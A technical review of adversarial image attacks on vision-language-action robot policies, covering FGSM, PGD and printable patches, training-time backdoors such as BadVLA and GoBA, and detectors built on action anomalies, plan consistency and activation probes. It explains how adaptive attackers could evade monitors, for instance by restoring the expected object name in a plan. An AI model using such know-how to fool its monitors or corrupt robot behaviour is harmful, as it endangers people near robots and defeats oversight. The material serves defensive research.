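# Detecting adversarial attacks on the cameras of robot policies: scores, thresholds, fused monitors and defended success

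## How robot policies read images and how attacks on those images make them fail

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Given a picture of a table and the sentence "pick up the tomato sauce and place it in the basket", it outputs commands for the arm until the job is done or time runs out. Developers start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting network replaces the separate programs that older robots used to recognise objects, plan a path and drive the motors.

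That arrangement makes the policy depend heavily on the camera image. An adversarial attack is a change to a network's input, computed to make the network fail. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes of this kind can flip the label an image classifier gives. On a robot the wrong output is a movement, so the arm can close on air, knock something over or drift out of the camera's view. A detector is a program that runs beside the policy and raises an alarm when the images, or the policy's response to them, look wrong. Judging a detector requires knowing how often the undefended robot succeeds with and without the attack, and those figures depend heavily on how the attack works.

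### From image to movement

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, write a policy as three functions, one inside the other:

$$a_t = f_a\big(f_r(f_v(o_t),\, \ell)\big)$$

The image at time step $t$ is $o_t$ and the instruction is $\ell$. The vision encoder $f_v$ cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. The reasoning step $f_r$, which many policies lack, then processes these numbers together with the instruction. The action head $f_a$ turns the result into a command $a_t$ of seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it, and one to open or close the gripper.

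Most attack papers target OpenVLA, an openly available policy with about seven billion parameters. It picks each number in a movement command from 256 evenly spaced values. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that shifting the choice to a neighbouring value barely changes the arm's movement, so a useful attack has to shift it much further. With an image classifier, by contrast, any wrong label is an error.

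Trinh and colleagues compared three policies that differ in whether and how they reason before acting. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate descendant of OpenVLA, has no reasoning step. DeepThinkVLA (about three billion parameters) writes a short plan in words, then follows it. RD-VLA (half a billion parameters) passes its internal numbers through the same block of layers twelve times before acting, which is a form of reasoning but leaves no text that a person or program could inspect.

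These policies all run in a closed loop, in which the policy processes a camera image, the arm moves, and the camera captures the changed scene. Some policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, before they process another image. Small errors can build up in this loop. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong movement changes the positions of the robot and the objects, which changes the next image and can make the next movement worse. An attacker therefore doesn't need to cause a large error on any single frame. The robot has one source of information besides the images, which is proprioception, its own measurement of its joint positions. Changing the camera image cannot corrupt that measurement.

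Nearly all the numbers in this field come from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial suite tests whether the robot can use spatial relations, such as telling the bowl next to the plate from the one on the stove. The Object suite tests whether it can identify objects, the Goal suite varies what it has to achieve, and the Long suite combines several steps in each task. The simulator checks whether the task is complete. The raw success rate is the share of episodes in which the undefended policy completes the task within the step limit. Many attack papers report the failure rate instead.

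### What the attacker knows and may change

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines two extremes of how much an attacker knows about the policy. A white-box attacker has the policy's architecture, weights and gradients, and can calculate how each pixel influences the action. A black-box attacker sees only the policy's outputs. A transfer attacker falls between the two, computing the attack on a different model, usually a public one, and expecting it to work on the target policy too. This expectation is often reasonable because many robot policies are built from a public checkpoint.

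An adaptive attacker knows the defence as well as the policy. Confusing adaptive attacks with white-box attacks makes defences look stronger than they are, because a white-box attack can use every weight of the policy without accounting for the detector. Such an attack is a strong test of the policy, but it doesn't test how well the detector withstands attempts to evade it.

The other half of a threat model is what the attacker may do to the image. One family of attacks changes every pixel by a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in a single step:

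$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $L$ is a loss that grows as the policy's action moves away from the one it would have taken on the clean image. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every colour value in the image, the direction that increases the loss. FGSM pushes each value by the full amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction and stops. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

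$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any value that differs from the clean image by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, and Trinh and colleagues set the size of each to $\varepsilon/4$. The usual limit is 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, so a mid-grey of 128 may end up anywhere between 120 and 136. The clean and attacked images look nearly the same to a person.

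The second family alters one region as much as it likes and leaves the rest alone. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the result as

$$v' = (1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta$$

where $v$ is the image, $\delta$ the adversarial patch, and $p$ a mask that equals one inside the patch and zero outside. Their patch measures 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area.

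To run PGD-10 against a moving robot, an attacker must intercept the camera feed and rewrite every frame before the policy needs it. That speed is hard to reach: in experiments by Trinh and colleagues, an episode under PGD-10 took roughly ten times as long as a clean one. A patch attack is easier to carry out because the attacker only needs to print the patch. Trinh and colleagues say their pixel attacks are worst-case diagnostics, not models of physical attacks. A real robot is therefore more likely to face a patch, but pixel attacks reveal more about how thin the policy's margin is.

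### Success without a defence

The baseline of Trinh and colleagues covers the four LIBERO suites with three random seeds each. Each combination of suite and seed is a cell of 50 episodes (five attempts at each of ten tasks), so each figure below averages twelve cells, or 600 episodes.

| Images | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.2 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
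| FGSM, 4/255 | 83.8% | 75.0% | 87.7% (transfer) |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transfer) |
| PGD-10, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

In the random-noise row, noise with σ = 0.2 shifts a typical colour value by about 50 levels out of 255, far more than the eight levels PGD-10 may use, yet it barely harms OpenVLA-OFT and DeepThinkVLA. PGD-10 makes these two policies fail because of the direction of its changes. Random noise alone lowers RD-VLA's success rate to 14.8%, so anyone protecting that policy has to plan for a faulty camera doing almost as much harm as an attacker.

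Averages over the four suites also hide large differences between them. DeepThinkVLA's average success rate of 49.8% under PGD-10 comes from 66.7% on Object, 63.3% on Spatial, 51.3% on Goal and 18.0% on Long, where the policy reaches only 80.7% even without an attack. Long tasks have more steps, so an error has more room to grow. Defence results reported only on Object therefore start from a much higher success rate under attack than results reported on all four suites.

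DeepThinkVLA holds up best of the three policies under PGD-10, but this is weak evidence that its written plan protects the robot. The policies differ in size, backbone, action head and training as well as in reasoning, and there is only one policy of each kind. When Trinh and colleagues emptied DeepThinkVLA's plan and kept everything else the same, success under random noise went from 92.7% to 91.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They ran that comparison only on noise and clean images, so the plan's effect under PGD-10, the stronger attack, is still unknown.

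The researchers tested whether errors compound as RD-VLA makes repeated passes through the same layers by running the policy with four, eight and twelve passes. If errors compounded, the change in the action should have roughly doubled between eight and twelve passes, but it grew by only half a per cent. They concluded that the weakness is built into the architecture and does not accumulate with depth. Their own data leave some doubt about this. The average change in the action was almost identical at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255 (1.51 against 1.54), so it may have reached a ceiling, in which case it would stay flat across depths even if smaller errors do compound. Either way, success under attack was zero at all three depths, so using fewer passes does not protect the policy.

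### Was the attack strong enough?

With no defence, OpenVLA-OFT still achieves 83% success under FGSM, a one-step attack, at 8/255. An attack that takes ten smaller steps within the same limit reduces success to 18.2%, so FGSM misses most of the damage possible within that limit. Reporting 83% success under FGSM would therefore not show that a detector added to the policy works, because the policy does as well without one.

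The FGSM results contained a warning sign. An attack should do more harm when it is allowed to change the image more. On DeepThinkVLA, success falls steadily from 86.2% to 25.8% as the limit on the change rises from 2/255 to 32/255. On OpenVLA-OFT, success falls from 96.2% to 83.8% at 4/255 but then hardly moves, ending at 78.8% at 32/255. A curve that flat usually means that the attack is changing the image in a poor direction, so a larger change does not help.

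The FGSM entries in the RD-VLA column are from transfer attacks, which Trinh and colleagues computed on DeepThinkVLA and then applied to RD-VLA. They skipped white-box FGSM on RD-VLA because PGD-10 is the stronger attack on the same model. RD-VLA's higher success rate under FGSM at 8/255 (65.2%, compared with 55.8% for DeepThinkVLA) therefore doesn't show that it is more robust, since only the attack on DeepThinkVLA was computed with the target model's own weights. Under white-box PGD-10, RD-VLA never succeeds.

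Gradient-based attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not lead to harmful images that exist close by. The network then looks more robust than it is. Trinh and colleagues checked OpenVLA-OFT for this in two ways. They first averaged each gradient over two randomly altered copies of the image, shifted by up to two pixels and slightly brightened or darkened, so that the attack would not depend on details of one exact image. This technique, known as expectation over transformation, strengthened PGD-10 by only 1.7 percentage points on average. They then ran the Square Attack, which tries out changes to the image without using gradients. It left success at 95.5%.

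The paper treats masking as refuted. The first check supports that conclusion, but the second supports it less well, because the Square Attack had only 100 tries at an image with about 150,000 colour values. The main text also misreports the first result. It states that the gap between FGSM and PGD-10 shrinks to four points or less on three suites, but the detailed figures show that four points is the size of the change that averaging made, and that the gap remains very large. On the Goal suite, with averaging, the policy succeeds in 94.0% of episodes under FGSM and 10.0% under PGD-10. The paper attributes this gap to a loss surface that curves sharply, so that one straight step overshoots while ten short steps follow the curve. This is plausible, but the paper leaves the direct test for later work.

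Attack strength is less of a concern for OpenVLA-OFT, because PGD-10 already does severe damage and, with the averaging, reduces success to 0% on every suite at 16/255. DeepThinkVLA's 49.8% needs more caution. Trinh and colleagues held the written plan fixed while computing the image change, but the policy wrote a new plan when it saw the altered image, so the attack never searched for images that spoil the plan. At 4/255, ten steps were no more effective than one, with success at 75.5% and 75.0% respectively. A variant of PGD-10 that they designed to evade a detector was also more effective against the policy on the Object suite, where it cut raw success from 68.0% to 48.7% within the same pixel limit, though it made little difference on Spatial. The 49.8% is therefore best read as an upper bound on this policy's success against a determined attacker, and a defender who uses it as a baseline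 may be setting that baseline too high.

The opposite mistake is to test an attack on a robot that already fails without it. Trinh and colleagues also ran the original OpenVLA, without further training, on SimplerEnv, a second simulated benchmark. On the task of picking up a can of cola, the clean policy succeeded in only 10% of episodes, well below the 30–60% that others have published. FGSM then raised success by 28 points and PGD-10 by 33, because the policy had been repeating some systematic error and the attacks disrupted it. They excluded the task from their comparisons. On the other three tasks, PGD-10 lowered success by between 20 and 45 points, while FGSM lowered it by 35 points on one and 5 on another, and raised it by nearly 7 on the third. A change in success rate measures an attack's effect only if the clean policy succeeds often enough for the attack to lower that rate. For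 the same reason, a higher success rate with a defence on a task like the cola one doesn't show that the defence works.

### Patches that a printer can make

Wang and colleagues (ICCV 2025) carried out the first systematic study of patches against VLA policies. They designed patches with three aims. The first is to push the chosen movement numbers toward whichever end of their range is farthest from the correct value, which produces large, violent motions. The second is to turn the hand away from its correct direction of travel. The third is to force a command the attacker has picked. In their tests this command was zero, which stalls the arm along one axis.

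The patches covered neither the objects nor the robot, so the policy could still see everything it needed. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of clean episodes, in 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and in 100% with the strongest patch of the first type. Patches of the second type caused failure in up to 89.7% of episodes. Results for the third type depended on which number the attacker fixed. Fixing one of the rotations caused failure in only 67.6% of episodes, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation. On a real arm, over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating, the attack succeeded a little more than 43% of the time.

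Yan and colleagues compared places for the patch. On the robot's arm, it caused failure in every episode on all four suites. Among the objects in the scene, it caused failure in between 64.0% and 94.6% of episodes. They ran only five trials per task, which is enough to show that the patch causes more failures on the arm, but too few for the exact percentages to be reliable.

The early patch attacks required access to all of the victim model's weights. Most later attacks require less. Xu and colleagues use only the encoders, the part of the policy that turns image and text into numbers. They optimise the patch to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its output without the patch, and to change as much as possible how well each piece of the image matches the words of the instruction. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by computing a patch on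 one public model, OpenVLA, for use on others. Part of the method draws the attention of the instruction's most influential words toward the patch, wherever it is in the image.

| Patch | Access | Victim | Success, clean → patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | all weights of an OpenVLA model | OpenVLA | 76.5% → 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | encoders of the victim | OpenVLA | 74.7% → 0% |
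| Xu and colleagues | encoders of the victim | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% → 35.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | encoders of the victim | π0 | 85.4% → 53.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA only | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% → 5.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA only | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% → 43.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA only | π0 | 92.0% → 86.0% |

π0, in the last row, is the important exception. It comes from a different family, with its own backbone, training data and way of generating movements, and it loses only six points to a patch from OpenVLA. The same patch severely harms policies in the OpenVLA family. On present evidence, patches transfer within a family but rather poorly outside it, though an attacker with π0's own encoder can still do serious damage to π0.

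Larger patches generally do more harm. Lu and colleagues computed a patch from real-world recordings and tested it at several sizes in simulation on OpenVLA-OFT. The policy's success rate was 79.8% when the patch covered 3% of the image and 20.8% when it covered 10%.

Papers on patch attacks need a control with a meaningless patch, but the results of these controls differ. A patch of random noise the same size as the adversarial patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about five percentage points in Wang and colleagues' tests and by about 21 in Xu and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is placement, since Wang and colleagues chose spots that hid nothing, while Xu and colleagues concede that their patches may sometimes cover an object. Defenders can subtract the noise patch's effect from the attack's, because some of the failures would occur with any conspicuous patch in the image. A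 detector that catches only conspicuous patches may be responding to how they stand out rather than to the adversarial pattern.

Both groups noticed that their optimised patches tend to look like pieces of a robot arm. They suspect that the vision encoder relies too much on the arm because the same one appears in nearly every training image.

Attackers need less and less data to make an effective patch. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 2026) compute a fixed patch from only the opening frames of an episode and leave it in place for the rest. Wang, Xu and Li (*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, 2026) made seven kinds of patch using only the Spatial suite, and these reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10% on all four suites.

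### What a defence has to contain

A defence against these attacks starts by computing a score that should stay low on clean images and rise on attacked ones. The score may come from the robot's movements, its written plan, activity inside the network, or a comparison between the image and the joint sensors. The defence raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The builder sets this threshold using clean runs, which determines the false-positive rate, the share of clean frames, steps or episodes that trigger an alarm.

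If one score is too weak, the builder can combine several. The fused monitor of Trinh and colleagues does this and stops the robot at every alarm, but under PGD-10 DeepThinkVLA completed fewer tasks with it than with no monitor. Task success therefore depends heavily on how the robot responds to an alarm. It can stop, call a person, or cover the suspicious part of the image and carry on, and only the last option lets it finish the task without help. The deciding measure is the defended success rate, the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task with the defence switched on, for both clean and attacked images. The builder then has to repeat the measurement against an adaptive attacker, who has read the detector's code and searches for images that defeat the policy while keeping the score below the threshold.

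## Scoring the policy's actions, written plans and internal activations

A suspicion score can come from the commands sent to the arm, the plan that some policies write before acting, or the numbers that pass between the policy's layers. Researchers have tested most of these scores on problems other than attacked camera images, such as swapped words in a plan, ordinary task failures or tampered training data, so strong published results may not hold for image attacks.

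### Unusual movements

The action-anomaly score of Trinh and colleagues compares each command with the commands from clean runs of the same task. For task $k$, the builder computes the average clean command $\mu_k$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how much each of the command's seven numbers varies and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new command $a_t$ is then

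$$d_k(a_t) = \sqrt{(a_t-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (a_t-\mu_k)}$$

This distance expresses a deviation in units of normal variation. For example, suppose a command has only two numbers, which vary independently in clean runs with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02. If a new command deviates from the average by (0.1, 0.06), the first number is off by one standard deviation and the second by three, so the squared distance is 1² + 3² = 10 and the distance is about 3.2. The second number contributes nine tenths of the squared distance, even though its deviation is smaller, because it rarely moves that far in clean runs. A deviation of (0.2, 0) is larger in absolute terms, but its squared distance is only 4.

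The squared distance also depends on the correlation between the two numbers. If they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, the same deviation of (0.1, 0.06) has a squared distance of about 14. A deviation of (0.1, −0.06) has a squared distance of about 41, because the two numbers move in opposite directions.

Raw distances are hard to compare between tasks because some tasks involve more varied movement than others. Trinh and colleagues therefore convert each distance to a rank $\psi_t$ between 0 and 1, the share of clean distances for that task that are smaller. A rank of 0.97 means that the command is further from the average than 97% of clean commands. The conversion gives every distance beyond the largest clean one a rank of 1, so the score cannot distinguish a slightly unusual command from an extreme one. It also spreads clean commands evenly over the ranks by construction,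 so a clean episode of 300 steps will contain about three commands ranked above 0.99.

The score takes little compute, since the whole monitor adds only about 0.01 milliseconds per step. How well it works depends on the policy. On RD-VLA, it flagged every episode under PGD-10. On DeepThinkVLA, with a threshold at which 3.5% of clean episodes raised an alarm, it flagged only 19.8% of episodes under PGD-10 at 8/255, although the attack made about half of them fail. The published rates imply that it flagged roughly 24% of the attacked episodes that failed and 15% of those that succeeded, so it only weakly predicts whether the robot is about to fail.

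The weakness comes partly from how the distance is defined, since it depends on the command and the task but not on the moment. Opening the gripper gets the same score above the basket, where it is normal, as it does halfway there, where it ruins the task. The formula also assumes that clean commands form a single cloud around one average, but a pick-and-place task has several clusters (reaching, grasping, lifting, releasing). A command between the clusters may be close to the average even if it never occurred in a clean run.

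Other action scores need no record of clean commands. One of them, STAC, compares two successive action chunks over the steps where they overlap, on the theory that a failing policy's chunks will be inconsistent. *SAFE* (2025), a study of task-failure detection, tests STAC with ten sampled actions per step. The failures were ordinary ones, with no attacker, yet STAC detected them on only one of two closely related policies. On tasks held out from training, its AUROC for failure was 0.85 on π0-FAST but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on π0. Drawing ten samples instead of one also slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2.

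### Plans that disagree with the instruction

A program can check the plan that DeepThinkVLA writes before it acts. The plan–action consistency score is a weighted sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$\phi = 0.5\,S_{\text{object}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{direction}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{gripper}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{text}}$$

Trinh and colleagues took the form and weights of $\phi$ from their earlier *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026). The object part compares the object named in the plan with the one in the instruction, using a list of 29 LIBERO objects. The direction part looks for eight words such as "left" and "toward", and the gripper part for seven words such as "grasp" and "release". The last part checks that the plan is structured like a sentence and meets a minimum length. The program computes $\phi$ at every step and averages it over the episode. A high value means agreement, so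 the suspicion score is $1-\phi$.

If the instruction is to pick up the tomato sauce and the plan mentions only the milk, the object part falls from 1 to 0 and the total drops by half a point. The score handles this case best. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object in DeepThinkVLA's plans with a random one from the list, the AUROC was 0.996. The object part alone reached 1.000, while the direction, gripper and text parts each stayed at 0.500, which is chance. Despite its name, the score in practice checks whether the plan and the instruction mention the same object, and the robot's movements barely affect it.

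Changes to the camera image are much harder to detect with this score. The table lists the score's performance alongside DeepThinkVLA's success rate under the same kind of attack. Without an attack, the success rate is 93.0%.

| Change | AUROC | Flagged at a 10% FPR | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object swapped in the plan | 0.996 | 100% | 87.0% |
| Words of the plan shuffled | 0.498 | 10.0% | 95.5% |
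| FGSM, 2/255 | 0.673 | 28.0% | 86.2% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 0.617 | 24.0% | 75.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.551 | 19.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.692 | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 0.637 | 38.0% | 25.8% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.625 | 20.0% | 93.3% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.2 | 0.463 | 8.5% | 92.7% |

The false-positive rate is per plan in the first two rows and per episode in the others. The score is nearly perfect at detecting an attack that lowers the robot's success rate by six points, but close to chance at detecting FGSM at 8/255, which lowers it by 37 points. The score also doesn't rise steadily as the image attack gets stronger, so a builder could not use it to judge how serious an attack is.

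There is no AUROC for PGD-10, but the alarm rates suggest the same conclusion. At its own calibrated threshold, the consistency score flagged 4.2% of episodes under PGD-10 and 3.7% of clean episodes.

The two kinds of attack also require different access. To swap a word in the plan, the attacker must have access to the running policy after it writes the plan and before it computes the action. An attacker with that access could put the correct object name back where the program looks for it, which makes the score no better than chance.

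Trinh and colleagues attribute the poor results on images to the policy using the same encoded image to produce both the plan and the action. A change to the image shifts both together, so they stay consistent with each other. Some of their data support this. Under FGSM, the wording of the plans changed substantially (an edit distance of about 0.4, where 0 means identical text), and larger changes in the plan went with larger changes in the action, with a correlation of 0.44.

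A simpler explanation may account for more of it. The attack doesn't change the instruction, so the policy can copy the right object name from it into the plan however distorted the image is. That name carries half the score's weight, so the score stays high. The plan would then pass the check without having moved "together" with the action. The average score never fell by more than 0.022 under FGSM or random noise. If the object part were all-or-nothing and the rest of the score didn't change, a drop of 0.022 would mean the plan lost the right name in about 4% of steps.

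A monitor that read plans better would also be limited, because DeepThinkVLA's movements follow its plan only loosely. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) altered the policy's plan and compared the resulting actions with the original ones. The actions differed in 18.6% of cases when the plan was removed and in 22.2% when it was replaced with gibberish. The plan therefore has some influence, but correcting a wrong plan did not reliably correct the movement. Even a plan that matches the instruction perfectly is therefore weak evidence that the arm will carry it out.

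### A stated limit on how far the score can fall

Trinh and colleagues also offer a formal reason why consistency scores should fail on attacked images. Because plan and action come from the same encoded image, they state that the average score can differ between clean and attacked episodes by at most one minus the clean average:

$$\big|\,\bar\phi_{\text{clean}} - \bar\phi_{\text{attacked}}\,\big| \;\le\; 1-\bar\phi_{\text{clean}}$$

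Over 200 clean episodes the average was 0.867, which puts the limit at 0.133.

The shared image does not imply this limit. The score averages 0.867 and cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by only 0.133, but a detector relies on the score falling under attack, and it can fall by as much as 0.867. For example, an altered image could make the policy mistake the milk for the tomato sauce, write "milk" in every plan and reach for the milk. The plan and action would agree with each other, but the score would still fall by up to 0.5 because the plan would no longer match the instruction. The limit holds only if the policy's plans stay nearly as consistent on attacked images as on clean ones, which is the point in question.

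The largest shift in the average across all the FGSM and random-noise settings was 0.022, at FGSM 16/255. This result covers only those attacks, none of which was designed to change the plan.

A shift of 0.022 can matter even though it is far below 0.133, because detection depends on how the shift compares with the ordinary spread of clean scores. In those 200 episodes, the standard deviation of clean scores was about 0.025. If clean and attacked scores both followed bell curves with that spread, a shift of 0.022 would give an AUROC of about 0.73. The measured value at that setting was 0.692. The paper acknowledges that its limit concerns averages and that the AUROC figures are what count, so a builder should go by those.

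### Training a probe on hidden states

Between the image and the command, the policy computes long lists of numbers at each layer, known as hidden states or activations. A probe is a small model that takes these numbers and estimates something about the situation. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, give the simplest form, a linear probe:

$$\hat{y}_t = w^\top z_t + b$$

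Here $z_t$ is the activation at one layer, averaged over the pieces of image and text. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the policy unchanged. The builder runs the policy on many episodes, records the activations, labels each one, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the estimate matches the label. For a yes-or-no label, a further function converts the result to a probability. The policy already computes the activations, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. *SAFE*'s probes add less than a millisecond.

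A probe's training labels determine what it can detect. A probe trained on failed and successful episodes estimates failure, so it may miss an attack that has not yet disturbed the task. One trained on patched and unpatched images estimates whether a patch is present, even if the patch does no harm.

### What probes detect in robots

*SAFE* uses the last layer's activations to predict task failure. In one version, a small network turns the activation $e_\tau$ at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

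$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Training pushes the totals up in failed episodes and down in successful ones. It needs only the outcome of each episode, not the moment when things went wrong. The simulated tests covered four combinations of policy and benchmark, three of them on the Long suite of LIBERO. Some tasks were held back from training.

| Score | AUROC for failure, training tasks | AUROC for failure, new tasks |
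|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, running total | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Cosine distance to nearest recorded activations | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Least likely token in the action | 0.558 | 0.616 |

The last row averages only the two policies that output actions as discrete tokens. On familiar tasks, plain distances between activations do as well as the trained probe. On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance loses most of its advantage over chance on one benchmark (0.884 to 0.528), presumably because a new task produces unfamiliar activations even when nothing is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar drop on the policy π0.5. A detector trained only on activations from successful runs fell from 0.904 to 0.634 on new tasks, while *SAFE*'s probe, which was also trained on failures, fell from 0.930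 to 0.896.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a probe that needs no failures for training. It estimates what fraction of the task remains, and the score is the gap between this estimate and the fraction that should remain at that time:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big)$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If runs usually take 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. A probe output of 0.7 at that step gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The method reached an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. An attack that stalls the arm should raise this score, but only if the probe's own estimate survives the attack, and it too comes from the altered image.

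Failure detectors of this kind can score well just by tracking elapsed time, because failed episodes tend to run until the step limit and successful ones stop early. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate such monitors, cites an example from an earlier study, RESCUE. A simple count of action chunks reached an AUROC of 1.000, and a monitor of task progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637 once it had to judge from the early part of the episode. *SAFE*'s evaluation guards against this by cutting every episode of a task to the length of the shortest one.

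Monitors are also less accurate on a real arm than in simulation. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), monitors that use a limited set of named features inside the policy reached median AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on a real robot. The researchers suspected that the scores were low because there were too few recorded attempts, so they cut a simulated data set for OpenVLA to the same size. The monitor still reached 0.86 to 1.00 on the smaller set, which suggests that the shortage of data was not the main problem.

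Probes can estimate more specific things than failure. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (ICML 2026) describes a probe that predicts which point in space the policy is about to grasp. A mismatch between that point and the intended target triggers slower, more computationally intensive checks. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, estimate the positions of objects from the activations and use these estimates to help the robot recover from failed grasps, which raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from 69.6% to 74.1% on a benchmark of altered scenes. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that a probe's confidence about the direction of the next movement was a useful sign of failure in π0.5.

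Neither *SAFE* nor *Adaptive Safety Probing* reports a result under a white-box image attack. The failures in both papers come from missed grasps, dropped objects and unfamiliar tasks. An attacked robot also misses grasps, so their detectors might well respond, but probably only after the damage has begun.

### Probes on attacked policies

The closest test so far is *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), which attacked π0.5 with a patch computed from the policy's weights, using Wang and colleagues' method of pushing a movement number far from its correct value. The patch appeared for three or ten intervals of ten frames each during an episode. A linear probe on the fifth layer estimated whether each frame contained the patch. With three intervals, it caught 81.8% of patched frames and falsely flagged 0.39% of clean ones. With ten intervals, the figures were 84.9% and 0.71%.

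The probe got these good results on the same patch it had trained on. Horiba and colleagues also tested it on other patches. It flagged 5.7% of frames with a plain white patch, 2.2% with a black one and 100% with a patch of random noise. It had most likely learned to recognise busy texture, and this test gives no evidence that it could tell a harmful pattern from a harmless one. A second probe, trained on a picture of a robot gripper, caught every frame with that picture but at most 23% of frames with any of the other three patches, and it falsely flagged 9.5% of clean frames. An attacker could change the patch more easily than the defender could collect examples of every patch.

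The gripper picture also suggests that the main attack used to test the probe may have been fairly weak. The picture was not optimised against the policy, yet with ten intervals it reduced success to 4.4%, compared with 26.0% for the optimised patch.

When the probe fired, Horiba and colleagues weakened one internal feature that tended to be active when the patch was present. This raised success from 26.0% to 32.4% with ten intervals. With three intervals, success rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, a difference that could be due to chance over 500 episodes. With the patch permanently in view, success fell from 12.4% to 9.0%. A printed patch in the scene is permanently in view, so this combination of probe and response lowered success against the most likely physical attack.

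The check with meaningless patches should be routine. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue the general point in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using a model that operates a computer from screenshots. A probe on that model separated clean inputs from ones with malicious instructions almost perfectly, but it could have been responding to any addition to the screen rather than to malice.

More work exists on backdoors, where the attacker tampers with the policy's training so that a trigger in the scene later switches on harmful behaviour. Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, a backdoor compromises the policy's weights, but the detection task is similar. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses each layer's activations to measure uncertainty for every piece of the image. In the two attacks studied, triggers made this uncertainty unusually uniform across the scene. The paper treats attackers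 who adapt to the defence as a boundary case, in which the robot should stop safely and recovery is not guaranteed.

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector with two parts. One learns what the policy's encoded inputs normally look like, and the other learns to predict how activations change from one layer to the next and scores the prediction error. The detector was trained on clean episodes from three tasks and tested on other tasks. Against BadVLA, a backdoor that ruins the task, it caught every triggered episode and falsely flagged 0.57% of clean ones. Against GoBA, which redirects the robot to a goal of the attacker's choosing, it caught 83.4% of triggered episodes and falsely flagged 8.6% of clean ones. These results require the defender to have caught the backdoor once already, because the system selects the pair of layers that the second part monitors only after it has confirmed a first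 incident.

In the same experiments, Fu and colleagues' detector matched *TMT* on BadVLA, but on GoBA it flagged a larger share of clean episodes (50.9%) than of triggered ones (18.0%). Five general-purpose anomaly and failure detectors were also weak on GoBA, with AUROCs between 0.14 and 0.63. ReDiffuser, which had the highest AUROC of the five, flagged 0.3% of clean episodes but caught only 15.1% of triggered ones.

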